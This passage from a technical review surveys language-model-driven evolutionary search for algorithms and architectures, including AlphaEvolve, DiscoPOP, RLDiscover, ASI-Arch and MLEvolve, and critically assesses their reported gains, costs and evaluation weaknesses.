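The saving grows when the entries are blocks of a larger matrix. For matrices with 1,024 rows and columns, five levels of blocks need $48^5$ multiplications instead of $49^5$, which is about 10% fewer. Earlier methods also used fewer than 49 multiplications for the 4-by-4 case, but they do not work on blocks.

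### Faster training at Google

Google used AlphaEvolve to speed up the training of Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve runs on. Much of the training consists of multiplying large matrices, which the software splits into tiles that fit the chip's memory. AlphaEvolve evolved the rule for choosing the tile sizes. The evaluator measured real running times on half of the matrix shapes that users had needed, and Novikov and colleagues kept the other half for testing.

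The new rule made the operation 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%, so the operation probably takes up about a twentieth of training time. Developing the rule took days instead of months. It lets the chip complete each training step faster but doesn't change the learning algorithm. Researchers have since used AlphaEvolve on learning algorithms too, including some for games with several players.

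Google now sells access to the system through its cloud service, according to Tamulevičius, one of its engineers.

### From possible programs to plausible ones

A search of this kind can in principle produce any program, but the language model determines which programs are likely. Suppose that, for a given prompt, the model has a probability $p$ of writing a program that beats the current best. The search then needs $1/p$ samples on average to get one. For random programs in Real and colleagues' linear regression test, $p$ was about one in ten million. If a model succeeds one time in a hundred, the search needs only 100 samples on average. But if $p$ is close to zero because the necessary idea resembles nothing in the training data, thousands of extra samples will hardly help. Evolution can raise $p$ by putting better programs in the prompt.

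In the image classifier example, the language model's edit replaced Adam with AdamW, with the stated reason that AdamW is generally the better choice. A random search might need many evaluations to find the same edit, but the edit introduces no new idea. AlphaEvolve's search for activation functions, described earlier, showed the same bias towards known ideas.

Familiar ideas can still combine into new results, such as the cap set of 512 vectors, and a bias can even help. On a smaller version of the problem with 3,003 vectors, three of five FunSearch runs found a full solution, and all three solutions had a symmetry that fewer than 1% of full solutions have. Short programs with loops tend to produce regular patterns, so this bias probably came from the programming language as well as the model. Romera-Paredes and colleagues noticed the symmetry by reading the evolved code, then solved the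 larger problem by restricting FunSearch to symmetric solutions.

Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, studied what models do during a search. They recorded 121 runs of four systems on mathematical and programming problems, and used a language model to sort the edits into nine types. The most common type was hyperparameter tuning. Structural changes were rarer, but their odds of improving the score were about 1.5 times those of other edits. Edits that brought in an outside software library seemed even more likely to help, but the labels for that type agreed poorly with human judgement.

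About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted from the same lineage, typically about five iterations earlier. This share grew during 118 of the 121 runs.

### Cheaper searches

Several systems from 2026 are designed to get more from each call to a model. *TurboEvolve* (Yang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) has the model write several different programs in one reply. If the prompt costs 3 cents to process and each program costs 1 cent to write, five separate calls cost 20 cents, while one call for five programs costs 8 cents. The programs also tend to differ more than those from separate calls, because the model can take account of the ones it has already written.

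TurboEvolve adjusts the number of programs generated per call as the search progresses. Each island starts with five. The number rises by two, up to seven, after three calls in a row without an improvement to the island's archive, and falls by two after three in a row that each bring an improvement. Yang and colleagues compared TurboEvolve with competing systems on the same API budget, using five mathematical problems and three tasks that involved speeding up code for graphics chips. They report that TurboEvolve achieved better results for the money and varied less between runs.

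Letting a cheap model write most of the programs also saves money. In *SpecEvo* (Ha, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), four copies of a small model continuously propose programs, and GPT-5 contributes only occasionally. When the search is going well, GPT-5 combines ideas from several good programs. If progress slows, it repairs a weakness in the best program, and if progress stops, it tries an approach that the population lacks. The small model then writes five variations on each program that GPT-5 contributes.

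After every 50 evaluations, the small model also rewrites a note of up to 500 words about which ideas have worked and which errors recur. Only 35% of prompts include the note, so that the search doesn't rely on it too heavily. Ha and colleagues tested the system on 176 tasks and report that it matched or beat systems built on a single frontier model while cutting API costs by up to 80%. On a set of 36 combinatorial problems, it scored 3.8% higher than the best competitor.

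### Remembering attempts or retraining the model

In the systems described so far, the main model's weights stay fixed during a search. TTT-Discover and ThetaEvolve instead use reinforcement learning to update the weights after each batch of attempts, with the evaluator's scores as rewards. The model becomes more likely to write programs like those that scored well, but the updates require a lot of computation.

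*Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) replaced weight updates with a written memory. One part of the memory lists practical lessons, such as how to avoid a common error, and the other collects ideas from edits that raised the score. Before generating new programs, the model selects some of these ideas and works out how to apply them to the current program.

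Three versions of each system were compared. In the second autocorrelation problem, a program has to construct a function that maximizes a certain ratio. In the third autocorrelation problem, a lower score is better.

| System, model and problem | No adaptation | Updated weights | Written memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTT-Discover, Qwen3-8B, second problem | 0.9448 | 0.9472 | 0.9492 |
| TTT-Discover, gpt-oss-120b, second problem | 0.9537 | 0.9591 | 0.9608 |
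| ThetaEvolve, Distill-Qwen3-8B, second problem | 0.9474 | 0.9469 | 0.9481 |
| ThetaEvolve, Distill-Qwen3-8B, third problem | 1.5193 | 1.4930 | 1.4642 |

The memory gave the best score on all five problems in the study, used 83% to 85% less computation than updating the weights, and took about half as long. However, Liu and colleagues were comparing their own method with a rival one, and they took the scores for updated weights from the original papers instead of rerunning those systems. Some of the differences in score are also tiny.

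AlphaEvolve scored 0.8962 on the second problem in 2025, using much larger models. A model with 8 billion parameters reached 0.9448 without adaptation (no memory or updates), and the best adaptation added only 0.0044. Most of the improvement over AlphaEvolve must therefore have come from other parts of the set-up, such as the prompts, the starting programs or the amount of computation.

### Evolution compared with repeated sampling

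If most of the good ideas come from the model, prompting it repeatedly with the same question might work as well as evolution. This is difficult to test on AlphaEvolve because its code is not public, but open systems such as OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve soon followed (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, 2025). Another open system, *CodeEvolve* (Assumpção, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025), matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks.

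Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, compared ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling sends the same prompt many times and keeps the best program. Sequential sampling works in batches, and each new prompt contains a random selection of earlier programs that ran successfully, whatever their scores. Neither method chooses parents by fitness. On nine mathematical problems, each method could spend $20 per problem on Gemini 2.5 models. The table gives five of the results, with AlphaEvolve's published scores for reference:

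| Problem | AlphaEvolve | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First autocorrelation (lower is better) | 1.505 | 1.522 | 1.535 | 1.519 |
| Second autocorrelation (higher) | 0.8962 | 0.8955 | 0.8739 | 0.8795 |
| Uncertainty inequality (lower) | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Packing 26 circles (higher) | 2.63586 | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 |
| Kissing number, 11 dimensions (higher) | 593 | 402 | 438 | 438 |

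Independent sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of the nine mathematical problems, and sequential sampling did so on six. The simple methods took one to three hours per problem, compared with about ten for ShinkaEvolve, because they can run many programs in parallel. Both also beat ShinkaEvolve on eight of ten programming contest problems, with 50 programs per method. The mathematical comparison used only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem, so a win or loss on any one problem is weak evidence. AlphaEvolve's large lead on the kissing number suggests that a bigger budget or more expert knowledge matters on some problems.

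The formulation of a problem often mattered more than the search method. All the methods improved the best known bound for the uncertainty inequality from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that programs could search a wider class of functions, and every method reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the first.

Hints in the prompt also had a large effect. ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt for packing circles contains the best known result and advice on where to put large and small circles. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with this prompt, but in one of three with a plain description of the problem. When two systems are tested with different prompts, a difference in their results may therefore come from the prompts.

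Simple tuning can also account for part of the gain. Pelleriti and colleagues took programs from the middle of evolutionary runs and tuned their constants with a standard method, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 cases, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the whole run. In one run on a geometry problem, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 iterations, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886. The best programs were typically four to six edits away from the starting program, so most iterations contributed nothing to them directly.

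These findings seem to conflict with the tests of FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, in which removing evolution clearly made the results worse. One possible reason is that the models have improved. FunSearch used a small, fast model that rarely wrote a good program without a good example to build on, whereas Gemini 2.5 Pro may often write one from the problem description alone. Many programs in the newer tests also run their own numerical search, which leaves less for evolution to improve. The results of sequential sampling suggest that carefully choosing the parents adds little on these problems. They are not evidence against building on previous work, because sequential sampling still gives the model earlier programs.

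Noisy scores can also make any search look better than it is. Gideoni and colleagues had each method design a procedure in which a small model answers competition mathematics questions. The accuracy of the winning procedures fell by more than 10% from the questions used in the search to new ones, while the accuracy of taking the most common of several answers fell by only about 5%. The new questions were probably harder, but the searches had also picked procedures that scored well by chance.

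The comparison closest to discovering learning algorithms used ten machine learning competitions from the website Kaggle. Each method had 24 hours and one GPU per competition. Sequential sampling beat AIDE, a system built for such competitions, on six of the ten, while independent sampling beat it on two. Seeing earlier programs evidently helped more here than on the mathematical problems, where independent sampling had kept up fairly well.

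## Learning algorithms written by language models

Most results in the previous section were mathematical, and an evaluator could often check them exactly. Learning algorithms are harder to score because the result of a training run depends partly on random numbers. Researchers have nevertheless had language models write machine learning code, from a single loss function to an entire project.

### DiscoPOP, a loss for learning from preferences

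After a language model has trained on large amounts of text, developers usually fine-tune it on human preferences. People compare two answers to the same prompt, and training should make the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely and the rejected answer $y_l$ less likely. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a standard hand-designed method, compares the model with a frozen copy of itself from before this stage:

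$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)}$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the model and the copy give to an answer. They start equal, so $\rho$ starts at zero. If the preferred answer becomes 1.5 times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, $\rho = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. DPO minimises $\log(1+e^{-\beta\rho})$, which falls steadily as $\rho$ rises. The constant $\beta$ controls how far the model moves away from the copy.

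In *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 write replacements for this loss in Python. The first prompt contained several existing losses and their scores. If a new loss failed some simple tests, they sent the error message back to GPT-4. They used each valid loss to fine-tune a model with 7 billion parameters. They then scored the model on MT-Bench, a set of conversations in which GPT-4 grades the answers out of ten, and added the score to the prompt for the next attempt.

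In a trial of the same loop on image classification, GPT-4 first proposed a standard loss with softened labels, then tuned its constant, tried a squared error, and finally combined the two. The search for a preference loss also produced mainly combinations. After about 100 attempts, Lu and colleagues picked out seven losses, and they named one of them DiscoPOP. With $x = \beta\rho$ and $\tau = 0.05$, it is:

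$$f(x) = \big(1-\sigma(x/\tau)\big)\,\log(1+e^{-x}) + \sigma(x/\tau)\,e^{-x}$$

The sigmoid $\sigma$ shifts the weight from DPO's loss to an exponential loss as the model comes to favour the preferred answer. Both losses existed before the search, so the new element is the way DiscoPOP mixes them. The mixture has an odd shape:

| $\beta\rho$ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.974 | 0.974 |
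| −0.12 | 0.755 | 0.786 |
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.847 |
| 0.07 | 0.659 | 0.878 |
| 0.24 | 0.580 | 0.785 |
| 0.50 | 0.474 | 0.607 |

DPO's loss falls all the way down the table. DiscoPOP's loss has a dip at about −0.12 and a bump at about 0.07, and training starts between them. Gradient descent on a single pair of answers would therefore begin by making the rejected answer more likely. Lu and colleagues call the gradient where training starts surprising, and suggest that it might help by adding randomness or by changing which examples matter as training goes on. The trained models did improve, so many pairs must get past the bump, presumably because the steps are noisy and all pairs change the same parameters.

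In a test that asked for positive film reviews, a model trained with $\beta = 0.01$ wrote mostly negative ones, and Lu and colleagues suspect that it was stuck in the dip. With $\beta$ at 2.5 or above, training collapsed. The search had tested losses only at $\beta = 0.05$.

The table below compares the search scores with results on two other tasks. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 compares the model's answers with its own, and the adjusted column corrects for the grader's preference for long answers. The last column gives the share of comparisons in which the model's summary beat a human one. The second row is for a model that other developers trained with DPO.

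| Loss | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, adjusted | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 7.888 | 11.23% | 12.81% | 88.27% |
| DPO, other developers | 7.810 | 11.99% | 14.73% | – |
| DBAQL | 7.978 | 10.68% | 11.41% | 84.71% |
| PADLL | 7.941 | 14.07% | 14.89% | 88.54% |
| DiscoPOP | 7.916 | 13.21% | 14.78% | 87.63% |

DBAQL had the highest score in the search but did worse than DPO on both new tasks. DiscoPOP came sixth among the seven losses. Lu and colleagues chose it partly for its unusual shape and after seeing the results on other tasks, so those tasks are not a fully independent test. Results also vary when the loss stays the same. The two DPO models differ by 0.078 on MT-Bench, nearly as much as DBAQL's lead of 0.090. On the adjusted AlpacaEval score they differ by 1.92 points, while DiscoPOP leads the better of them by 0.05.

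PADLL did at least as well as DiscoPOP on these tasks and is simpler. It multiplies DPO's loss by 0.9 and halves the result when $\rho$ is negative, so it is a known loss with different weights on the examples.

### Reinforcement learning with the usual methods banned

In *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson had language models write complete update rules, including any extra networks that a rule needs. They fixed only the policy network, the optimiser (Adam) and most of the exploration method. To steer the search away from familiar algorithms, they told the models not to use temporal-difference targets, policy gradients or actor-critic designs, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates values. The banned techniques include the main ideas behind DQN, PPO and A2C.

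In 65% of cases, the model rewrote one major part of a rule, using the rule's scores and error messages as a guide. Otherwise it combined two rules, and the search favoured pairs that had high fitness and different code. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best fitness was about 0.50 when selection of the second rule ignored differences in code, 0.56 when it considered only those differences, and 0.65 to 0.69 when it weighted fitness and differences equally.

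Each run lasted ten generations, and each generation produced 24 new rules per island. Scoring a rule took 25 training runs, five in each of five environments. A generation took about 30 hours on four GPUs, so a full run used about 1,200 GPU-hours. Two runs with GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69, while two with Claude Opus 4.5 reached only 0.37 to 0.47. Sygkounas and colleagues did not study the rules from Claude further.

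The best rule from one GPT-5.2 run, CG-FPD, learns by planning. It trains a model of the environment that predicts the next state, the reward and whether the episode ends. At each update it proposes many short sequences of actions, uses the model to predict their outcomes, and refines the proposals towards the ones that scored well. It then averages the first actions of the sequences, giving more weight to higher scores $S_i$:

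$$a^{\text{teach}} = \sum_i w_i\, a^{(i)} \qquad w_i = \frac{e^{S_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{S_j/\tau}}$$

Suppose two sequences have scores of 2 and 1, their first actions are 0.5 and −0.1, and $\tau = 1$. The weights are then 0.73 and 0.27, so the target is about 0.34. The policy learns to copy this target and later acts without planning. The best rule from the other run, DF-CWP-CP, also learns a model of the environment. The rule uses calculus to find how the policy should change to improve the predicted outcomes, and gives less weight to uncertain predictions.

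The table shows the average of the best scores reached during training, with the strongest of up to four hand-designed algorithms for comparison. The search did not use the last two environments.

| Environment | Best hand-designed | CG-FPD | DF-CWP-CP |
|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | −128.1 (PPO) | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| LunarLander | 250.1 (DQN) | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| Acrobot | −61.9 (DQN) | −90.6 | −78.7 |
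| HalfCheetah | 4,989 (SAC) | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | 95.0 (PPO) | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Walker2d | 4,595 (SAC) | 1,604 | 1,298 |

At least one evolved rule beat every hand-designed algorithm in three of the ten environments. Both rules tied in two easy environments and lost in the other five. Sygkounas and colleagues tuned the evolved rules' constants after the search, but don't report doing the same for the hand-designed algorithms. The comparison also uses the best score during training, which hides the fact that the evolved rules often got worse again before training ended. Adding a value estimate to CG-FPD's planner lowered its best scores, for example from 241 to 195 on LunarLander, but made them vary less between runs.

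Sygkounas and colleagues describe both rules as new combinations of existing mechanisms, not fundamentally new forms of update. The opening prompt banned imitation learning and cross-entropy methods, which search by repeatedly refining proposals towards the best ones. But CG-FPD uses the cross-entropy method to plan and then trains the policy to imitate the plan, so enforcing such a ban requires checking the code.

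### RLDiscover and the strength of the baseline

Li, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *RLDiscover*, took the opposite approach by starting from working versions of PPO, DQN and SAC (an actor-critic method for continuous control) and having a language model improve them. They divided each algorithm into five Python functions, which process the observations, set the value targets, calculate the loss for the value estimates, calculate the loss for the policy, and add rewards for exploration. For DQN, they kept the policy loss function fixed.

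At first the search changes one function at a time. It picks the function with the highest value of:

$$\bar r_k + c\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{n_k}}$$

Here $\bar r_k$ is the average gain from past changes to function $k$, $n_k$ is the number of times the search has picked it, and $t$ is the total number of picks. A function picked once gets twice the bonus of a function picked four times, so the search returns to functions it has rarely picked. The factor $c$ shrinks over time. In the next phase, the model can change any combination of functions at once, and its prompt includes short notes on what has worked.

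Each search was limited to 240 candidates. A candidate first trained for 50,000 steps with one random seed, which took about nine minutes. Up to 30 candidates then trained for 200,000 steps with two seeds, and the best five trained for the full length, usually a million steps with three seeds. Each search took about 87 GPU-hours, whereas fully training every candidate would have taken about 1,330. However, the early test discards algorithms that start slowly but finish well.

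Li and colleagues ran a separate search for each of 26 combinations of task and algorithm, and the evolved program beat its starting point every time. The median gain was 39.8% for SAC, 83.6% for PPO and 32.1% for DQN. The largest gain was 363-fold, on a task where a robot arm pushes an object, but the starting program had scored almost nothing. The evolved program averaged 1,825 on that task, with a standard deviation of 1,875 across three seeds.

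Much of the improvement for SAC reflects a weak starting point. Li and colleagues repeated nine of the SAC searches from stronger open-source code, and the median gain fell to 2.6%. These are five of the nine tasks:

| Task | Own code | Evolved from it | Open-source code | Evolved from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 5,094 | 9,054 | 11,002 | 11,065 |
| Walker2d | 3,883 | 5,430 | 4,672 | 4,690 |
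| Ant | 3,733 | 3,786 | 4,075 | 5,189 |
| Hopper | 2,475 | 2,781 | 2,361 | 2,833 |
| Cheetah run | 302 | 647 | 713 | 856 |

On HalfCheetah, the search raised the score of the team's own code by 78%, but the result was still below that of open-source code that was already available. When the search started from the open-source code, it improved the score on all nine tasks, though on six of them the gain was smaller than the combined spread between training runs. Because all nine scores rose, the search probably improves strong code slightly.

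### What RLDiscover changed in the code

Of the best evolved SAC programs for the 17 tasks, 16 replaced the squared error in the value loss with a loss that limits the effect of large errors, such as the Huber loss. An error of 10 produces a gradient ten times as large as an error of 1 under the squared error, but the two gradients are the same size under a Huber loss with a threshold of 1. All five PPO programs and three of the four DQN programs made the same kind of change. The idea is old, and the original DQN already used it. Nine of the SAC programs also set the scale from a running average of recent errors, which is a newer idea.

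In 11 of the 17 SAC programs, a logarithm compresses the observations:

$$\text{symlog}(x) = \text{sign}(x)\,\log(1+|x|)$$

An observation of 100 becomes about 4.6. DreamerV3, a hand-designed algorithm, had used a similar function.

The best candidate for a new mechanism is a change in how SAC uses its two value estimates. SAC normally uses the lower one to guard against overestimates. Many evolved programs instead mix the lower estimate with the average of the two, and change the proportions during training. If the estimates are 8 and 10, SAC normally uses 8, while an equal mixture of 8 and the average, 9, gives 8.5. Programs for walking and running moved from the average towards the lower estimate, while programs for robot arms and driving moved the other way. Li and colleagues say that nobody had proposed such a schedule for SAC. The schedule is a small addition to a known method, and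 its direction depends on the task, which suggests that the search partly fitted it to each one.

Li and colleagues also tested each of four evolved SAC programs on eight tasks that had not been used to evolve it. Three programs beat the team's own SAC code on six or seven of the tasks. The fourth, evolved on Walker2d, beat it on only two. That program switched behaviour after fixed numbers of steps, whereas one that generalised better switched according to the fraction of training completed.

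The code also helped explain a failure. On Ant, the search that started from the team's own code gained only 1.4%. The resulting program was the only one of its kind to keep the squared error, and three of its five functions had not changed. Li and colleagues concluded that the search had explored too little, and the 27% gain from starting with the open-source code supports this.

### Optimisers and the ASI-Arch architectures

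Lion is still the best-known automatically discovered optimiser, and it came from an older kind of search that didn't use language models. *Navigating LLM Valley* (2026), a review of optimisers for language models, gives Lion as its example of a discovered optimiser. *ASI-Evolve* (2026) applies language-model search to training algorithms, training data and model architectures.

The most publicised results concern architectures with linear attention. In ordinary attention, a model compares each token with all the earlier ones, so the work grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention instead stores the past in a memory of fixed size. In DeltaNet, a hand-designed example, this memory is a matrix $S$. Each token has a key $k$ and a value $v$, and the model updates the matrix by:

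$$S_{\text{new}} = S + \beta\,(v - Sk)\,k^\top$$

The memory currently returns $Sk$ for the key, so the update corrects the error in that output. This is the delta rule that Chalmers's search rediscovered in 1990, here used inside the model. For a key of length one and $\beta = 0.5$, a memory that returns 6 when the value is 10 will return 8 after the update.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution*, built a system called ASI-Arch to improve on DeltaNet. In each cycle, a language model receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others from the top 50, and advice from a store of about 150 notes on earlier papers. It writes a new design in code, along with the reasoning behind it. Other model calls check that the idea is new and that the code is valid. The system then trains a network with 20 million parameters, repairs the code if it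 crashes, and writes an analysis for later cycles. The fitness is:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\big[\sigma(\Delta_{\text{loss}}) + \sigma(\Delta_{\text{benchmark}}) + \text{judge}\big]$$

The first two terms measure the improvement over DeltaNet, and the sigmoid limits how much a very large improvement can count. The third is a language model's grade for qualities such as novelty, efficiency and elegance. As designs improved, the first two terms levelled off, so the grade had more influence on which designs survived late in the search.

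ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments, and 1,350 of the designs beat DeltaNet and passed the first filters. Xu and colleagues retrained about 150 of them with 340 million parameters and counted 105 as state of the art. They trained the best five with 1.3 billion parameters on 15 billion tokens. The project took about 20,000 GPU-hours.

The first version of the paper, from July 2025, was titled *AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*. It claimed "the first demonstration of Artificial Superintelligence for AI research" and a scaling law for scientific discovery. Critics objected that the gains could be random variation and that a straight line on one graph is not a law. The number of successful designs did grow steadily with the number of experiments, but any search with a constant success rate produces such a line, and the count doesn't measure how large the improvements were. The current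 version has a plainer title and more modest claims.

### How much better the new architectures are

This table gives average accuracy for the 1.3-billion-parameter models. The search used the eight development benchmarks, but not the other six, to score designs.

| Model | 8 development benchmarks | 6 new benchmarks | All 14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet | 55.76 | 44.74 | 51.04 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.09 | 44.28 | 50.46 |
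| Mamba2 | 56.47 | 44.61 | 51.38 |
| Best ASI-Arch design | 57.28 | 44.99 | 52.01 |
| Average of five ASI-Arch designs | 56.53 | 45.03 | 51.60 |

Xu and colleagues report that their best design gained 0.97 points over DeltaNet, nearly three times the gain of Mamba2, a strong hand-designed model. But it gained 1.52 points on the benchmarks used in the search and only 0.25 on the new ones, the pattern meta-overfitting would produce.

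The differences are also small compared with the likely noise, and the reported scores have no error bars. Allen-Zhu, a researcher at Meta, warns that noise often dominates comparisons of architectures at about this size, even with 100 billion training tokens. On BoolQ, one of the development benchmarks, DeltaNet scored 60.6 and Gated DeltaNet 54.0. That difference alone shifts the average over 14 benchmarks by 0.47 points, half the winning margin.

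All five new designs also trained 18% to 32% more slowly than DeltaNet and used 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues trained every model on the same amount of text, so DeltaNet used less computation. A fairer test would give DeltaNet the same training time as the new designs.

Most of the designs combine known parts. The best one has several parallel paths, some for nearby tokens and one for DeltaNet's long memory, and a gate for each path sets how much it contributes. In related designs the paths' shares must add up to 1, while here several gates can be fully open at once. Xu and colleagues had a language model classify the ideas behind every design by origin. It attributed 51.7% to earlier papers and 38.2% to the system's own experiments, and classified 10.1% as original. Among the 105 best designs, it classified 6.6% of the ideas as original.

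Some of the lessons carried over to other architectures. The system summarised its best designs as general rules and applied them to three other models with 340 million parameters. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points for GLA, whose structure is close to DeltaNet's, but by only 0.35 for Mamba2 and 0.14 for HGRN2. ASI-Arch's specialised set-up also made the search more efficient. When ASI-Arch and the general system OpenEvolve each made 120 attempts with the same language model, 37.4% of ASI-Arch's attempts produced a valid design, compared with 8.3% of OpenEvolve's.

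*ASI-Evolve* reports the same totals of 1,773 rounds and 105 successful architectures, so it is probably not a separate confirmation. Another project, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* (2026), evaluated only 63 candidates. Its best design, Context-First DeltaNet, adds a vector to the matrix memory of a recent hand-designed successor to DeltaNet. The vector provides the same information for every key, while the matrix's output depends on the key. At each token the model updates the vector first, then updates the matrix to correct only the remaining error. In the earlier example, where the memory returns 6 instead of 10, the vector might make up 1 of the missing 4 and leave 3 for the matrix.

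This changes how the memory learns, so it is a more specific change than adding another set of gates. The project reports that the design beat three related hand-made designs in the search and was still effective at about 1.3 billion parameters. This is stronger evidence than ASI-Arch's result because the larger models were trained on a standard budget of 100 billion tokens.

### Programs for a whole machine learning task

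A language model can also write the whole program that turns a dataset into predictions. In *Evolving Executable Pipeline Programs for AutoML with Language Models*, Kitharidis, Veenman and colleagues (2026) evolved programs that classify the rows of a table. Each program prepares the data, chooses one or more standard learning methods from a Python library and sets their constants. The researchers gave the language model only the type of task, the approximate number of examples and the types of columns. They withheld the names of the dataset and its columns so that the model couldn't reproduce a good solution from its training data.

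The researchers compared programs evolved in searches of 100 candidates each with conventional AutoML systems on 68 tasks. The version with GPT-5.4-mini was significantly better than two of these systems and a standard untuned method. It beat AutoGluon, the strongest conventional system, on 33 tasks and lost on 35. Two recent neural networks pretrained on many tables were more accurate than the evolved programs on most of the tasks the networks could handle. The search therefore matched good existing tools by recombining the same components, and its main advantage is that people can read and edit the programs it produces.

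Agents extend this approach to projects with many files and long training runs. The AI Scientist, which Chris Lu and colleagues introduced in 2024 and described in *Nature* in 2026, aims to automate AI research from end to end. MLEvolve has a narrower goal, which is to build the best possible model for a given dataset. Du, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MLEvolve*, describe a cycle with roughly these steps:

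```
parent = choose an earlier solution
notes  = similar attempts from the memory, good and bad
plan   = what to change, and why
code   = new program, or a small edit to the parent
result = run the code, and repair it if it crashes
reward = -1 for failure, 1 for success,
         2 for the best result in this branch
store plan, result and analysis in the memory
```

Early on, the system chooses parents with a formula much like RLDiscover's, which gives neglected branches a bonus. Later it increasingly picks from the best solutions overall, favoring those ranked higher. With three solutions, the chances from first to third are 55%, 27% and 18%. If a branch stops improving, the agent reviews its recent attempts there and may borrow from other branches. If the whole search stalls, it starts a new branch that merges ideas from several others.

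Du and colleagues tested MLEvolve on MLE-Bench, OpenAI's collection of 75 past Kaggle competitions. MLEvolve had 12 hours on one GPU and at most 500 steps for each task. With Gemini 3.1 Pro, it scored well enough for a medal in 65.3% of the tasks. The next best system, AIBuildAI, reached 63.1% in 24 hours with Claude Opus 4.6, and AIDE had reached 17.1% with the much older model o1-preview. These systems used different language models, so the scores don't show how much of the progress came from the search method.

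Tests that removed one part of MLEvolve at a time give better evidence, though they covered only 22 tasks. The full system won medals on 18 of them. It won medals on 15 without its new search method, on 15 without its memory, and on 16 when it wrote each program in one go instead of planning first and choosing between a rewrite and a small edit. The three-task difference suggests that the search method and the memory help, but it could partly be luck.

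A Kaggle medal requires a good solution to one problem, which existing models and careful tuning can often provide. The medal rate therefore measures skill in machine learning engineering and is not evidence of new learning algorithms, although the *MLEvolve* paper describes this work as machine learning algorithm discovery.

### Agents that run their own experiments

In FunSearch and similar systems, the language model's only information about how a program behaves is the program's official score. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan et al., 2026) lets the model study a program before submitting it. Each of three islands has an agent that keeps one long conversation throughout the search. The agent edits a program, writes scripts to study it, reads their output and decides when to submit, running up to ten scripts before each submission. It then receives the score and a list of the best programs so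 far, which sometimes includes programs from other islands.

One task was to pack items into bins as they arrive. The items had sizes from 20 to 100, and each bin held 150. The starting rule, Best Fit, puts an item into the fullest bin that has room for it. One agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 left, too little for any item. It then estimated how much space a bin would finally waste, depending on the room $L$ left in it now. Below 20 the expected waste $U(L)$ was simply $L$, and above 20 it was usually between 7 and 11. The agent's new rule puts an item of size $s$ into the bin with the highest value of:

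$$U(L) - U(L-s)$$

Suppose $U$ is 9 everywhere above 20, and an item of size 50 could go into a bin with 65 left or one with 100 left. The first choice leaves a gap of 15 that no item can fill, so its value is $9 - 15 = -6$. The second leaves 50, so its value is $9 - 9 = 0$. The new rule therefore chooses the second bin, whereas Best Fit would choose the first. The rule was the agent's first submission, and on the hidden test sequences it cut the excess over a theoretical minimum number of bins from 6.55% to 5.39%.

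To measure how much the experiments helped, Peng and colleagues ran the same system without them. They used three inexpensive language models and repeated each search five times. On a separate set of packing problems, the average excess was 2.9% to 4.1% with experiments, depending on the model, and 5.1% to 5.6% without. The version without experiments did no better than OpenEvolve, and FunSearch's rule had an excess of 5.3%. Experiments also led to better rules for scheduling jobs in a simulated factory.

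The experiments made these searches several times as expensive, though none cost more than $4.50 on average. They saved money on another task, recovering known equations from data. The agents found the right structure for 11 of 12 equations at a total cost of $6.54, compared with 6 of 12 for $12.12 without experiments. One equation contained a wave whose frequency the standard fitting method could not find. The agents tried many frequencies, fitted the other constants for each, and submitted the equation with the best frequency already filled in.

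This is stronger evidence for the method than a comparison between whole systems would be, because the two versions differed only in the experiments. But none of the tasks involved training a neural network. A script can quickly test a packing rule on hundreds of sequences, whereas even RLDiscover's shortest test of a learning algorithm takes about nine minutes. At that rate, running ten experiments before each of the 90 submissions in a packing search would take about 140 hours.

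## Neural networks, formulas and language models compared on the same tasks

Papers on algorithm discovery usually compare a new rule with hand-designed ones, but seldom test whether a different search method would have found a better rule. In *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, Goldie and colleagues (2025) applied several methods to the same three replaceable parts of a reinforcement learning algorithm: the policy penalty in PPO, the optimiser, and the agent's whole update rule.

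### Ways to fill a slot

The most direct method is to train a neural network as a black-box rule. Goldie and colleagues trained these networks with evolution strategies, except Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), which they trained with meta-gradients.

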